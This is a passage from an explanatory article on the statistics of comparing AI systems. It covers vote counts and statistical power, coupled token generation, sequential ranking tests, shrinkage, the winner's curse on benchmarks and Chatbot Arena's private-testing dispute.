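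Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that run-to-run variability usually contributed more to the error of a paired comparison than the choice of questions did, across many tests and model pairs. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, two models must differ by about 11 percentage points for a significant result if the evaluator treats their results as separate samples with one output per problem. Pairing the results by problem lowers this to 8 points, and averaging many outputs per problem as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the balance between these two sources of error could differ for essays or images. It also depends on temperature. On another coding test, the choice of questions contributed more at 0.2 and run-to-run variability more at 0.8.

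### How many votes a comparison needs

For votes, the required number depends mainly on how close the true win rate is to 50%. If δ is the distance from 50%, a two-sided test at the 5% level needs about

votes = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (4δ²)

to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84. The formula assumes independent votes and leaves out ties.

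| True win rate | Votes for 80% power | Votes for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 260 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,050 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 6,600 |
| 51% | 19,600 | 26,300 |

Halving the gap between a model's win rate and 50% quadruples the number of votes needed to confirm its lead. In November 2026, the top model on Arena's leaderboard led the second by 7 points, which corresponds to a win rate of about 51%. Confirming that lead would take nearly 20,000 direct votes between the two models.

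In the running example, 20 votes are enough for an 80% chance of a significant result in favor of the erratic system. Using ratings to show that the steady system has the higher average takes about 385 outputs from the erratic system, even if the judges make no errors. An evaluator with a small budget will therefore often find strong evidence that the erratic system wins more votes but no clear evidence that it is worse on average.

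#### How often studies collect too few votes

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) examined 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes each on Chatbot Arena. In six of them (17.6%), the win rate was within 10 percentage points of 50%. The median pair among those six would need about 506 votes to detect a preference with 90% power. Comparisons this close were somewhat rarer in a set of image votes (14.2%) and much more common in a set of code votes (41%).

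Lee concludes that many inconclusive studies had too few votes and don't show that the models are equal. This is statistically correct, but Lee also says in the abstract that most comparisons have small margins. In the Arena data, however, the median win rate of the stronger model was 82%, which takes only 26 votes to detect. Small studies are a problem mainly when the models are close in quality, as successive versions of one product often are.

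Lee also argues that carefully chosen prompts make differences easier to detect. For the same pairs of models, votes varied about 1.5 times as much between prompts on Arena as on MT-Bench's fixed set of questions. But the median margin was slightly smaller on MT-Bench, so the evidence is mixed.

To plan a study, Lee suggests collecting 30 to 100 pilot votes and putting the observed win rate into the formula. In one of Lee's examples, 50 pilot votes give a win rate of 56%, so the formula gives a sample size of 731 votes. I think this is risky, because the 95% interval around that win rate runs from 42% to 70%. If the true win rate is 52%, the study needs about 6,600 votes. It is safer to decide in advance what difference would matter and collect enough votes to detect it. If a win rate of 52% wouldn't change anyone's choice, there is no reason to collect the votes needed to detect it.

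Showing that two systems are about equal also takes many votes. Even if the true win rate is exactly 50%, an evaluator needs about 860 votes to have an 80% chance of showing that it lies between 45% and 55%.

Votes on the same prompt tend to agree, so each adds less information than an independent vote would. If each prompt gets m votes with a correlation of ρ, the evaluator needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many votes as if they were independent. With ten votes per prompt and a correlation of 0.1, detecting a 55% win rate takes about 1,500 votes instead of 780. Lee found almost no such effect on Arena, where visitors rarely enter the same prompt, but evaluators who use a fixed list of prompts should expect it.

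### Choosing prompts that separate the systems

Some prompts reveal little because both systems answer them in nearly the same way. Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Compare without Despair*, showed raters five pairs of summaries for each of 100 news articles, with the summaries in each pair coming from the same two models. Raters picked the same model across the pairs only 46% of the time. To find more informative prompts before collecting votes, Ghosh and colleagues propose a measure called separability:

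separability = (higher of the two systems' self-similarity) − (similarity between the systems)

Self-similarity is the average similarity between a system's own outputs for the prompt. By default, the method generates five outputs from each system and uses a program to compare their meaning and length. If one system's outputs have an average similarity of 0.9, the other's 0.6, and outputs from different systems 0.5, separability is 0.4, which is the higher self-similarity minus the similarity between systems. In the tests by Ghosh and colleagues, people and model judges voted more consistently on prompts with higher separability.

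Separability measures how different the texts are, not which are better, and it can be high even when votes are inconsistent. Suppose the steady system's answers to a prompt all resemble each other and the erratic system's answers look quite different from them. The formula uses the higher of the two systems' self-similarities, so the prompt gets a high score. But five votes on five different pairs would all favor the same system only 33% of the time, because the erratic system sometimes fails.

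Dropping prompts with low separability also changes what the win rate means. Suppose voters can't distinguish two systems on 70% of prompts, and on the rest one system wins 70% of votes. Its overall win rate is 56%, which takes about 545 votes to detect. About 50 votes would be enough if the evaluator used only the informative prompts, but reporting a 70% win rate would greatly exaggerate the difference users will notice. The evaluator should collect some votes on both groups of prompts and weight each group by how common it is.

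### Giving both systems the same random numbers

One system may beat another on a prompt just because of chance in how their tokens were sampled. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) reduces this effect by using the same random numbers for both models.

To sample each token, the software generates a random number for every token in the vocabulary, adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability, and picks the token with the highest sum. If the random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, this picks each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it. In coupled generation, both models receive the same random numbers at every step, in practice by running with the same random seed, so two identical models write identical answers. Coupling changes which outputs are paired but not either model's output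 distribution.

Suppose two models answer a true-or-false question, and one is right 70% of the time and the other 60%. Coupling works like drawing a single number between 0 and 1 for both models. The first model is right if the number is below 0.7 and the second if it is below 0.6, so only one is right in 10% of draws. With independent draws, only one is right 46% of the time. Coupling therefore cuts the variance of the difference from 0.45 to 0.09, so the evaluator needs only a fifth as many samples.

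In practice, the savings were smaller but still large. Comparing two small Llama models on computer science questions took 40% fewer samples, and comparing very similar models took up to 75% fewer. For very different models, coupling made essentially no difference. The method requires access to the models' token probabilities and, in its current form, models with the same vocabulary, so it suits a developer comparing versions of one model better than an outsider comparing rival products.

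#### When coupling changes the ranking

Coupling doesn't change the expected difference between two average scores, but it can change win rates. Corvelo Benz and colleagues construct an example with three models and two prompts, each of which has one better and one worse answer. Each model's win rate is an average over both prompts and both opponents, and a tie counts for neither model.

| Model | Better answer, prompt 1 | Better answer, prompt 2 | Average | Win rate, independent | Win rate, coupled |
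|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 100% | 70% | 15.5% | 5.3% |
| B | 48% | 90% | 69% | 15.7% | 2.3% |
| C | 50% | 89% | 69.5% | 16.2% | 3.0% |

The models rank C, B, A when their outputs are generated independently, but A, C, B when generation is coupled. More votes would not resolve this disagreement. Corvelo Benz and colleagues take it as a sign that a model's apparent advantage may come from the randomness of generation.

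The coupled ranking is the credible one here because it matches the order of the averages. The independent ranking is wrong because of how it treats ties. If each tie counts as half a win, both methods rank the models A, C, B, because win rates on tasks with only two levels of quality then depend only on success rates.

With more levels of quality, coupling can also make the ranking worse. Suppose systems X and Y each have five equally likely outputs. X's outputs score 2, 4, 6, 7 and 8, and Y's score 1, 3, 5, 9 and 10. Y has the higher average, 5.6 to 5.4, and wins 52% of votes when the outputs are independent. But if the shared random numbers pair the outputs in the order listed, X wins 60% of votes. Coupling wouldn't help with the running example either, because the steady system always scores 6.

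I would therefore use coupling to estimate differences in average scores, where it reduces the number of samples needed without changing the difference being estimated. A coupled win rate is harder to interpret, because users who try two products don't get outputs generated with matched random numbers.

In a test with 500 real questions and GPT-4o as the judge, coupling did separate two nearly identical models. Llama 8B and a compressed version of it shared first place under independent generation, but under coupling the original alone ranked first. Ties again counted for neither model, which may explain some of the change.

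### Stopping a test early

An evaluator who checks the results after every batch of votes and stops at the first significant result will too often report a difference between two equal systems. With five evenly spaced checks at the 5% level, the chance of this error is about 14%.

Sequential tests let an evaluator check the results repeatedly as votes come in. One such test uses imaginary bets on the votes. The evaluator starts with $1 and bets 20% of the current amount on system X before each vote, so a win multiplies the money by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8. If the systems are equal, the expected amount stays at $1, and the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most one in 20. The evaluator can therefore check after every vote and, if the money reaches $20, conclude that X wins more often than it loses. Reaching $20 takes about 150 votes on average if X's true win rate is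 60%, and about 30 if it is 80%.

AnyRank, the method that Badithela and colleagues developed for robot policies, extends sequential testing to rankings of several systems by average score. It works as follows:

1. The evaluator sets the acceptable chance of any wrong claim in the whole ranking, for example 10%, and divides this error budget among the pairs of systems. Pairs that seem easier to separate, perhaps from a simulation, can get a larger share. A bad guess wastes attempts but doesn't make the final claims less trustworthy.

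2. After each attempt, the software updates a p-value for each comparison that stays valid whenever the evaluator stops. It declares one system better when the p-value falls below that comparison's share of the budget.

3. The decided comparison's share then passes to the undecided ones. With four systems and an equal split, each of the six pairs starts with 1.67%. After the first decision, the other five have 2% each, and the last undecided pair has the full 10%.

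4. The software favors attempts that can help decide a comparison with a large share of the budget. If A beats B and B beats C, it also concludes that A beats C without a separate test.

With AnyRank, the evaluator can stop at any time and report a partial ranking, with undecided systems left as ties. On four robot policies, AnyRank needed about half as many attempts as a standard method that never passes on unused error budget. In a simulation with ten policies, it needed 3,259 attempts, compared with 5,191 for the standard method. With seven real policies and 5,106 attempts, AnyRank could show only that five were better than the sixth and the sixth was better than the seventh, while Bradley–Terry gave a complete order from the same data.

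The tests involved robots, but the method needs only independent attempts and scores within fixed limits, so it should also work for ratings from 0 to 10. It would be most useful where each output is slow or costly to produce, such as an agent's attempt at a task that takes hours.

### Estimating failure rates for each prompt

Repeated outputs show which prompts a system fails on, but five outputs give only a crude estimate of how often it fails. If none fails, the observed failure rate is zero, which is probably too low. In *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead start with a beta distribution that describes how plausible each failure rate is before testing, then update it with the results. After r failures in n outputs, Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + r, b + n − r), which has an average of (a + r)/(a + b + n).

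Under a Beta(1, 1) prior, all failure rates are equally plausible. After five outputs without a failure, the estimated failure rate is 1/7, or 14%, and there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 39%. An evaluator can use such distributions to calculate quantities that matter for a decision, such as the probability that the system fails more than a tenth of the time on at least 20 prompts. Longjohn and colleagues also use them to choose which prompt to run next, so that the evaluator generates fewer outputs for prompts whose failure rates are already clear.

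Their model treats each prompt separately. A hierarchical model also uses the other prompts, by assuming that all the failure rates come from a common distribution and estimating that distribution from the data. Suppose the estimated distribution is Beta(1, 4), which has an average of 20%. A prompt with three failures in five outputs then gets an estimate of 40% instead of 60%, because some of those failures were probably bad luck.

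*Beyond the Singular* (Zhang, Cai and Chen, 2026) uses a hierarchical model of this kind to estimate benchmark scores and the difficulty of each prompt. If a model repeatedly and unexpectedly fails a prompt, the answer key may be wrong. But the paper's 2025 version reports a true positive rate of only about 50% for detecting such errors, so a person still has to check the suspicious prompts.

### Rankings that depend on a few votes

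Even tens of thousands of votes may not settle which model ranks first. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. Their method estimates each vote's influence on the score gap between two models, removes the most influential votes and refits the Bradley–Terry model to confirm the change.

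| Data | Votes or games removed | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 | 29,845 |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | 61 | 24,469 |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 92 | 3,355 |
| NBA basketball | 17 | 109,892 |

The basketball result shows that the problem isn't specific to AI or to careless voters. When two competitors are nearly tied, a tiny change in the data can reverse their order. MT-Bench was the most robust of the AI datasets, possibly because experts judged carefully chosen questions. But it had only six models, so its leader may have been further ahead.

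In the two Arena votes, one version of GPT-4 lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such losses matter unusually much in a Bradley–Terry model, because a vote's effect on a score is proportional to the difference between the result and the predicted probability. That difference is 0.95 when a model with a 95% chance of winning loses, and 0.5 when a model loses to an equal opponent.

A strong but erratic system loses to weak ones when it fails, so discarding the votes that record these surprising losses could remove the evidence of its failures. The evaluator should read the outputs and remove a vote only if something went wrong with the vote itself.

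The removals that Huang and colleagues found are worst cases rather than everyday noise, as are the three reversed votes in the study by Oyarhoseini and colleagues. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues applied a stricter standard, requiring the lower-ranked model to move ahead by more than the confidence intervals, it took about 13 times as many changed votes on average. The top two models are best read as tied, which a leaderboard can show by giving them the same rank.

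### What to report

Published margins of error are often too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too low. A report on a comparison should include:

1. **The design.** Give the numbers of prompts, outputs per prompt, judges and ratings or votes, and say how the evaluator chose the prompts. State the temperature, and don't lower it just to make the results less variable, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises against.

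2. **The margin of error and what it covers.** Say whether it applies to new prompts or only to those in the test. When estimating it by resampling, resample whole prompts with all their outputs and votes.

3. **The difference between the systems.** Calculate its standard error from the paired results on each prompt. Two separate intervals that overlap don't show that the systems are equal.

4. **Run-to-run variability.** Give the share of prompts with mixed results and the number of serious failures, as well as the average.

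5. **The smallest difference that matters.** Fix it before collecting data and state the test's power to detect it. For a claim that two systems are equally good, also fix in advance how far apart they may be.

6. **A test of the method on one system.** Split one system's outputs into two groups, label them as different systems and run the whole comparison. If repeated splits show a significant difference much more than 5% of the time, the margins of error are too small.

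7. **Ties and random seeds.** Say how ties count and whether the systems shared random numbers, since both can change a win rate.

8. **The stopping rule.** Say whether the evaluator fixed the number of votes in advance or used a test that allows early stopping.

9. **Undecided ranks.** Show systems as tied when the data can't separate them, and give the number of votes whose removal would change the leader.

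## Why the best score overstates the system behind it

People usually test systems to pick the best one. The score of the system they pick is more likely to be too high than too low, because a lucky evaluation helps a system come first. A mediocre system can even beat a good one that was unlucky.

### Regression to the mean

We can split any score into two parts:

score = true quality + luck

A system's true quality is the average score it would get if the evaluation could go on forever. Luck is everything that made its score in this evaluation higher or lower than that average, such as the prompts, outputs and judges that happened to come up. Luck averages zero and is unrelated to true quality.

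Let σ_T be the standard deviation of true quality across a group of systems, and σ_E the standard deviation of luck, or noise. The scores then have a variance of σ_T² + σ_E². The share of this variance that comes from real differences between systems is the reliability coefficient:

r = σ_T² / (σ_T² + σ_E²)

To estimate true quality from a score, we need the straight line with the smallest average squared error. Its slope is the covariance of true quality and score, divided by the variance of the scores. Because luck is unrelated to quality, that covariance is simply σ_T², so the slope is r. The line passes through the group mean, which gives

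estimated true quality = group mean + r × (score − group mean)

If the group mean is 50 and r is 0.6, a system that scores 70 has an estimated true quality of 62, and one that scores 30 has an estimate of 38. These estimates are also the best guesses for the systems' scores on a second test of the same kind, though people often forget to make this correction when they predict. The scores are expected to move toward the mean even if the systems don't change, because the high scorer was probably lucky on the first test and the low scorer unlucky, and that luck doesn't carry over to the second test.

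Francis Galton described this pattern in 1886 after comparing the heights of parents and their adult children. Children of unusually tall or short parents were also taller or shorter than average, but only by about two-thirds as much.

### When one system's score is noisier than another's

The reliability coefficient depends on the noise, which can differ between systems. Suppose two systems, one steady and one erratic, come from a group whose true quality has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. This scale is separate from the 0–10 scale in the running example.

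| | Steady system | Erratic system |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 65 | 80 |
| Noise (standard deviation) | 5 | 20 |
| Reliability coefficient | 100/(100 + 25) = 0.8 | 100/(100 + 400) = 0.2 |
| Estimated true quality | 50 + 0.8 × 15 = 62 | 50 + 0.2 × 30 = 56 |

The erratic system scores 15 points higher, but its estimated quality is 6 points lower. It would need to score 110 to match the steady system's estimate. If quality and luck both follow bell curves, there is still a 27% chance that the erratic system is truly better.

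The formula penalizes too little evidence rather than variability itself. Scoring 16 times as many outputs would cut the erratic system's noise from 20 to 5, if all the noise comes from differences between outputs. If the system still averaged 80, its estimate would be 74, well ahead of the steady system's. When every system has the same noise, the correction brings the scores closer together but leaves their order unchanged.

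An evaluator may not know which systems are noisy. The next table is for a group in which half of the systems have a noise of 5, the other half have a noise of 20, and the evaluator has only the score to tell them apart.

| Score | Chance that the system is a noisy one | Estimated true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40% | 55.6 |
| 65 | 50% | 57.5 |
| 70 | 62% | 58.5 |
| 80 | 88% | 58.1 |
| 85 | 95% | 58.0 |

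Between 70 and 85, a higher score mostly indicates a noisy system and no longer indicates higher quality.

### When the top performers are not the best

In a 2012 model by the management researchers Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu, this effect is much stronger, and the very top performers have lower expected ability than those just below them. Liu and Tsay (2023), in *A normative theory of luck*, explain that performance in the model depends both on ability and on how strongly early success leads to more success. When this reinforcement is strong, a little early luck can grow until it outweighs ability.

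In a simplified version, each player plays ten rounds. Half of the players are skilled and win a round 70% of the time, and the rest win 50% of the time. The rounds are independent for half of each group. For the other half, reinforcement is total, so the result of the first round repeats in the other nine.

| Rounds won | Share of these players who are skilled |
|---|---|
| 7 | 69% |
| 8 | 84% |
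| 9 | 93% |
| 10 | 59% |

A player who wins nine of ten rounds is likely to be more skilled than one who wins all ten. About 98% of perfect records come from players with total reinforcement, who needed to win only once. Nine wins are possible only when rounds are independent, and in that case they are strong evidence of skill.

The result needs three conditions:

- **Success must reinforce itself.** If all rounds were independent, 97% of players with ten wins would be skilled.
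- **The strength of reinforcement must vary, and the evaluator must not know it.** An evaluator who knew which players had independent rounds could judge the two kinds separately, and more wins would then always be a better sign.
- **Ability must vary less than reinforcement.** If skilled players won 90% of rounds and the others 10%, then 93% of players with ten wins would be skilled, so picking the top performers would rarely be a mistake.

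Liu and Tsay cite an analysis of 8,297 acts on the American pop charts between 1980 and 2008. Acts with a top 20 hit reached only about 40th to 45th place on average with their next single. Acts that had peaked between 22nd and 30th had the best predicted position for their next single. This fits the model, but chart positions also depend on marketing and fashion, so the data don't isolate talent.

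Employers don't seem to allow enough for luck and circumstances. *When Reinforcing Processes Generate an Outcome-Quality Dip*, a later paper by Denrell and Liu, cites research showing that sports teams overpay for players whose past success doesn't last, and that banks overpay for star analysts who do worse after changing employers. These findings show that people overvalue high performers, but they don't show that the second-best performers would have been better choices.

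The later paper also describes a different pattern that can arise even when everyone knows that reinforcement is strong. Among action and adventure movies, average viewer ratings first rise with ticket sales, then fall at medium sales and rise again at the top. A movie that opens in many theaters but sells only moderately probably did not benefit much from its wide release, so it may be worse than one that sold less with little support. Dramas, which open in fewer theaters, showed no such dip.

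Arena's votes are blind, so a model's popularity can do little to win it more votes. Popularity can raise download counts more easily, because people often try a model that others already use.

#### How stricter selection can lower average skill

A reversal can also happen without reinforcement if luck has a long tail, meaning that huge strokes of luck are rare but not extremely rare. *When More Selection Is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) simulated an industry of 50 firms in which half of new firms have a skill of 1 and half have a skill of 0. A firm's performance is its skill plus luck. In every period, the worst 10% of firms leave and new ones replace them.

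When luck followed a bell curve and each firm kept the same luck for life, the share of skilled firms rose steadily. With long-tailed luck, the share rose at first, then fell back almost to 50%, so firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20.

This happens because the standard keeps rising as weak firms leave. The next table shows the chance that a firm with a given performance is skilled, under each of the simulation's two distributions of luck.

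| Performance | Bell-curve luck | Long-tailed luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 67% |
| 2 | 82% | 71% |
| 5 | 99% | 60% |
| 20 | Nearly 100% | 53% |

A skill of 1 makes a performance of 2 noticeably more likely, but it hardly affects the chance of reaching 20, which takes enormous luck with or without that skill. When luck is long-tailed, 65% of the firms that perform above 1.5 are skilled, compared with only 51% of those above 20.

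The paradox disappears when each firm's luck is drawn anew in every period, because firms must then pass many separate tests to survive, and skill helps with each one. In a third version, where luck accumulates from period to period, the share of skilled firms eventually declined if selection was strict enough.

A developer who repeatedly drops the worst variants of a model must similarly choose between reusing the same prompts and saved outputs in every round, which preserves each variant's luck, and using new ones, which replaces it. But an average of many scores between 0 and 10 can't have a very long tail, so the full paradox is unlikely in ordinary ratings. It is more plausible for measures without an upper limit, such as revenue or views.

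### The winner's curse

The highest score tends to overstate the quality of the system that earned it, even when every score is unbiased. If ten systems are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed noise, the highest score is on average 1.54 noise standard deviations above their true quality. Statisticians call this overestimate the winner's curse.

Suppose a company makes ten variants of the erratic system from the running example, all with the same output distribution and therefore a true average of 5.6. The company tests each variant on 50 outputs and compares the best variant's score with the steady system's 6.

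| Variants tested | Average excess of the best score, in noise standard deviations | Chance that the best variant averages more than 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 19% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 34% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 65% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 88% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 99.7% |

The highest-scoring of the ten variants averages about 6.2. The company would probably announce that it had overtaken the steady system, even though its variants are all equally good and all worse than the steady one.

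The error is smaller when the systems really differ, because quality then helps decide the winner. The expected excess of the best of ten becomes

1.54 × (1 − r) × √(σ_T² + σ_E²)

Suppose the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of ten scores then overstates its system's true quality by an average of 7.7 points if all ten systems are equally good, but by 3.4 points if their true quality has a standard deviation of 10. This overstatement, called the winner's curse, is therefore largest when the systems are close in quality.

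#### How much it affects AI benchmarks

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated the winner's curse on 14 AI benchmarks. The top score was too high by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points, and by more than one point on seven benchmarks. The largest correction was for a test of instruction following with only 50 tasks.

In an early 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, two of the 173 entries tied for first place at 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimated that this score was 0.9 points too high. The record rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Some of them may reflect real progress, but the size of the increase alone was not good evidence of it.

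Their method uses only the results already on the leaderboard:

1. Draw a random sample of tasks, with repeats allowed, that is smaller than the full set. For 500 tasks, the sample has 268.

2. Rank all the systems on this sample, and note how much higher the winner scores there than on the full set.

3. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.

4. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because a smaller sample has more noise than the full benchmark. Subtract the result from the leader's score.

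An average difference of 1.23 points would give the correction of 0.9. The samples have to be smaller than the full set because some of the gaps between systems on the full set are due to luck. In full-size samples, those gaps would be too large relative to the noise, and equally good systems would look different.

Xu and colleagues tested the method by ranking systems on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. It doesn't account for run-to-run variability, because the method reuses existing outputs. It can also overcorrect when the real differences between systems are about as large as the noise.

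#### Searching for the best prompt

The same problem arises when a developer tries many prompts with a single model and reports the best result. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should instead ask how well the whole search procedure would do on new tasks. Their method freezes a shortlist of prompts and repeatedly splits a new set of test questions in two. It uses one part to weight the prompts and the other to score them.

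The weights affect what the estimate means. In the main experiments, each prompt's weight was proportional to e^s, where s is its score between 0 and 1. If one prompt scores 0.8 and another 0.7, their weights are 52.5% and 47.5%, so the estimate is close to a plain average of the two. This avoids the winner's curse, but it measures the performance to expect from a prompt picked almost at random from the shortlist. A developer who will use only the best prompt should choose it first and then test it on new questions.

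### The dispute over private testing on Arena

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that private testing had distorted Chatbot Arena's rankings. They found that companies could test several unreleased variants anonymously and publish only one score. Meta tested 27 variants on the main site shortly before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

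In a test of how much luck can matter, the same small model, Aya-Vision-8B, was entered twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

LMArena, as the site was then called, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that the identical models' confidence intervals overlapped, that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, and that any company could test multiple variants if there was capacity.

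LMArena is right that the two scores are compatible. Each has a margin of about 21 points, so its standard error is about 11 if these are 95% intervals. Two copies of one model would then differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But the same noise makes private selection a problem, because the best of 27 identical variants would score about 22 points too high on average.

The two sides also disagreed about the size of the boost. Singh and colleagues give two figures from simulations, about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena objected that the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assume the variants differ. It estimated the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

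A rough calculation supports LMArena's figure. After 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest score among 50 equally good variants should be about 14 points too high. An 11-point advantage adds less than two percentage points to a model's win rate, but it could still decide first place, since the leader was 7 points ahead in November 2026.

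LMArena also argued that finding the best variant is a legitimate use of testing, which is true when the variants differ in quality. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 11, the best of 27 will score about 30 points above the average variant. About 13 points are real improvement and 16 are luck. A leaderboard that shows only the winning score doesn't let readers separate the two.

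#### What Arena changed

LMArena promised to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes after release, if its developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. Under its later and broader policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena marks the score of any model it tested anonymously as preliminary until the model has received enough new votes after release.

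Developers may still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw a model. The policy doesn't require them to publish how many they tried. Pre-release testing is common. According to LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact*, the site had hosted more than 300 such tests alongside over 400 public models.

Fresh votes remove the bias immediately only if they replace the old ones. If Arena combines the old and fresh votes, an 11-point error from 3,000 early votes falls to 5.5 points after 3,000 fresh votes and to 1 point after 30,000.

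Fresh votes also can't remove the advantage of tailoring a model to Arena's voters. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and a model judge, so the result may not apply to votes on the site.

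### Correcting a winning score

An evaluator can reduce the winner's curse by collecting new data, adjusting the scores, or doing both. Statisticians call the adjustment shrinkage because it moves each score towards the group mean.

1. **Record everything tried.** Count every variant, prompt and setting, including those dropped early, and publish the number with the winning score. Publishing all the scores is better still, as Singh and colleagues recommend for Arena.

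2. **Choose the winner, then test it again.** Draw fresh prompts as well as fresh outputs, because repeating the old prompts preserves any luck in which prompts came up. Test the closest rivals on the same fresh prompts, and compare the systems on the new scores alone.

3. **Estimate each system's noise separately.** With one output for each of n prompts, divide the standard deviation of the system's scores by √n. Don't use one figure for every system, because that would shrink steady systems too much and erratic ones too little.

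4. **Estimate how much true quality varies.** Take the variance of the systems' average scores and subtract the average noise variance. If the result is zero or less, the data show no real differences.

5. **Shrink the scores.** Calculate r for each system, apply the regression formula, and report both the original and the adjusted scores.

In the example with ten erratic variants, the noise in each average is 2.8/√50, or 0.40. A reader who knows that the company tried ten variants can calculate that luck alone could add 1.54 × 0.40, or about 0.6 points, to the best score. Subtracting this would lower the winner's score from 6.2 to 5.6.

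Shrinkage should give nearly the same answer. The variance of the ten averages will be about 0.16, which is what noise alone would produce, so the estimated variance of true quality is close to zero. That makes the shrinkage coefficient close to zero too, so every variant is estimated at close to the group mean of 5.6. In a fresh test of 50 outputs, the winner would also score 5.6 on average, and it would score above the steady system only 19% of the time.

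Fresh testing needs fewer assumptions but costs more. A company that can afford only 100 outputs per variant might use 50 to choose and spend the rest of its budget retesting the top few. Its choice would be slightly less reliable, but it could trust the final score.

### When shrinkage misleads

How much a score should shrink depends on the group of systems it is compared with. Suppose a new model scores 80, and the noise in that score has a standard deviation of 10. If the group is older models with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the new model's estimate is 65. If the group is its developer's recent models, with a mean of 75 and a standard deviation of 5, the estimate is 76. An evaluator should choose the group before seeing the scores, and use one that the new system could plausibly belong to.

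The formula is also wrong when the systems fall into distinct clusters. If half of the systems have a true quality of 30 and half 70, and the noise is 10, a system that scores 68 almost certainly belongs to the better half. The formula nevertheless lowers its estimate to 64, towards the mean of 50, even though no system has a true quality of 50.

Small samples can also hide the noise that shrinkage is supposed to correct. Five outputs from the erratic system have a 33% chance of all scoring 7. The estimated noise is then zero and the coefficient is 1, so the formula leaves the system's luckiest possible average, 7, uncorrected. The evaluator can avoid this by estimating noise from more outputs or from similar systems, or by assuming that some failures are possible. With the Beta(1, 1) distribution from Longjohn and colleagues, five good outputs imply a failure rate of 1/7. If a failure scores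 0, the estimated average is then 6, the same as the steady system's.

Shrinkage also can't correct an error that affects every output, such as a judge's preference for long answers. A system that benefits from that preference will score just as well on fresh prompts, so the evaluator will mistake the benefit for quality.

The formula estimates average quality, but some users need a different measure. For a novelist who keeps the best of three outputs, the evaluator should draw outputs in sets of three, score the best of each set, and apply any shrinkage to those scores.

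## Predicting a system's next outputs from those already seen

Someone deciding whether to rely on a model has to predict its future outputs. The regression formula allows for noise in the evidence, but people who predict by intuition often don't.

### Predictions as extreme as the evidence

Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, argue that people predict whatever outcome best matches the evidence, without allowing for how reliable the evidence is. In one experiment, statistics students read accounts of a single practice lesson by each of seven student teachers. Some rated the lesson against those of other student teachers, while others predicted how good the teacher would be five years later. The predictions were about as extreme as the ratings, although one lesson is weak evidence of a teacher's ability five years on. A user makes the same mistake by expecting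 a model to be excellent in general after reading one excellent answer.

In another experiment, people predicted students' grade averages from percentile scores. One group learned that the scores were the students' ranks by grade average, so they only had to convert one scale into another. A second group learned that the scores came from a test of mental concentration, on which a person's results could vary widely with mood and sleep. Both groups made almost the same predictions, with a gap of 50 percentile points changing the predicted average by about 1.5 grade points in each. The second group therefore did not allow for the noise in its scores. People did make less extreme predictions when the scores came from a test of humor, which they considered less relevant to grades.

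Even irrelevant evidence can lead people to ignore what they already know. Kahneman and Tversky told some participants that a group contained 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others the reverse. Participants correctly put the chance that a random member of the group was an engineer at 70% or 30%. But when they read a description that fitted both professions equally well, both sets of participants gave a median answer of 50%. Someone who knows that similar models fail on 10% of tasks could likewise ignore that rate after watching a polished demonstration unrelated to those tasks.

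Consistent evidence also makes people more confident, sometimes wrongly. In one study, participants predicted grades from two pairs of aptitude tests. All the tests were equally good predictors, but the scores were correlated in one pair and uncorrelated in the other. Participants were more confident in their predictions from the correlated pair, although two tests that measure much the same thing provide less information than two that don't. Five similar answers to one prompt may likewise be more reassuring than five uneven answers to different prompts, although the uneven ones are better evidence of how the model will do on the rest of the work.

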